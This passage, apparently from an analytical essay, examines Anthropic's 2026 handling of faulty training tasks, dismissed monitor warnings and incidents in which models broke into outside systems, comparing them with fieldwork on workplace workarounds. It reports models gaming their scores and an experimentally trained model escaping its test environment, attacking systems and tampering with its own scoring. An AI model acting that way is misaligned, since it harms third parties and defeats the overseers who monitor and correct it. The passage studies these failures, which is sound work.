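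Anthropic's disclosure is evidence of openness, because the two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins and it could probably have kept quiet. After finding the fourth incident, it searched about 481 million records, published the full record of the Mythos 5 run, and agreed to let METR investigate. But it started looking only after another company had reported the same kind of problem.

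### Warnings that people dismissed

The way Anthropic checks its training tasks matches earlier fieldwork more closely. A model practises on many tasks that a program scores. Some tasks are faulty and let the model get a high score by cheating, and it may then learn to cheat elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), automatic monitors flag suspicious tasks and a person decides what to do about each one.

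By spring 2026 the company was producing tasks faster than it could check them. Reviewers dismissed some warnings as false alarms, and faulty tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The engineers Shankar studied had also learned to ignore most of their alerts. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July.

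This case partly fits both workarounds and schedule pressure. The rule was that a person should judge each warning, and Anthropic admits that some of the judgements were wrong. The workload is a likely cause, though the company does not directly say so. No reviewer has described the work. Some may have looked carefully and made a mistake, while others may have dismissed warnings to get through the queue. Only the second would be a workaround, and a fieldworker sitting with the reviewers could probably have told the two apart within weeks.

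To test how much harm faulty tasks could do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that checking the tasks matters for safety, but because it used a high concentration of faulty tasks, it cannot show how much harm came from the few that reviewers let through. In September the company reported that it had found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

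Anthropic also slowed down several times in 2026. In February it threw away three days of training after a model began to game its scores. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month. Staff rebuilt the system, flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems, and put these back into use only after fixing them. After the July incidents, the company paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks and some of its security tests for a shorter time. It then added a monitor that can alert a person and block a model's attempt to escape from a test, and extended its monitoring to most of its own use of AI agents.

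In the largest effort, a security drive that also began in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and stopped work on most new features. Teams could return to their old jobs only after meeting strict criteria, which most had done by early summer. Perlow's printer engineers had no such protection from their deadlines. But in the drive Anthropic overlooked tests run with outside firms. One model had already broken into real systems from such a test in January, and at least one more did so in April.
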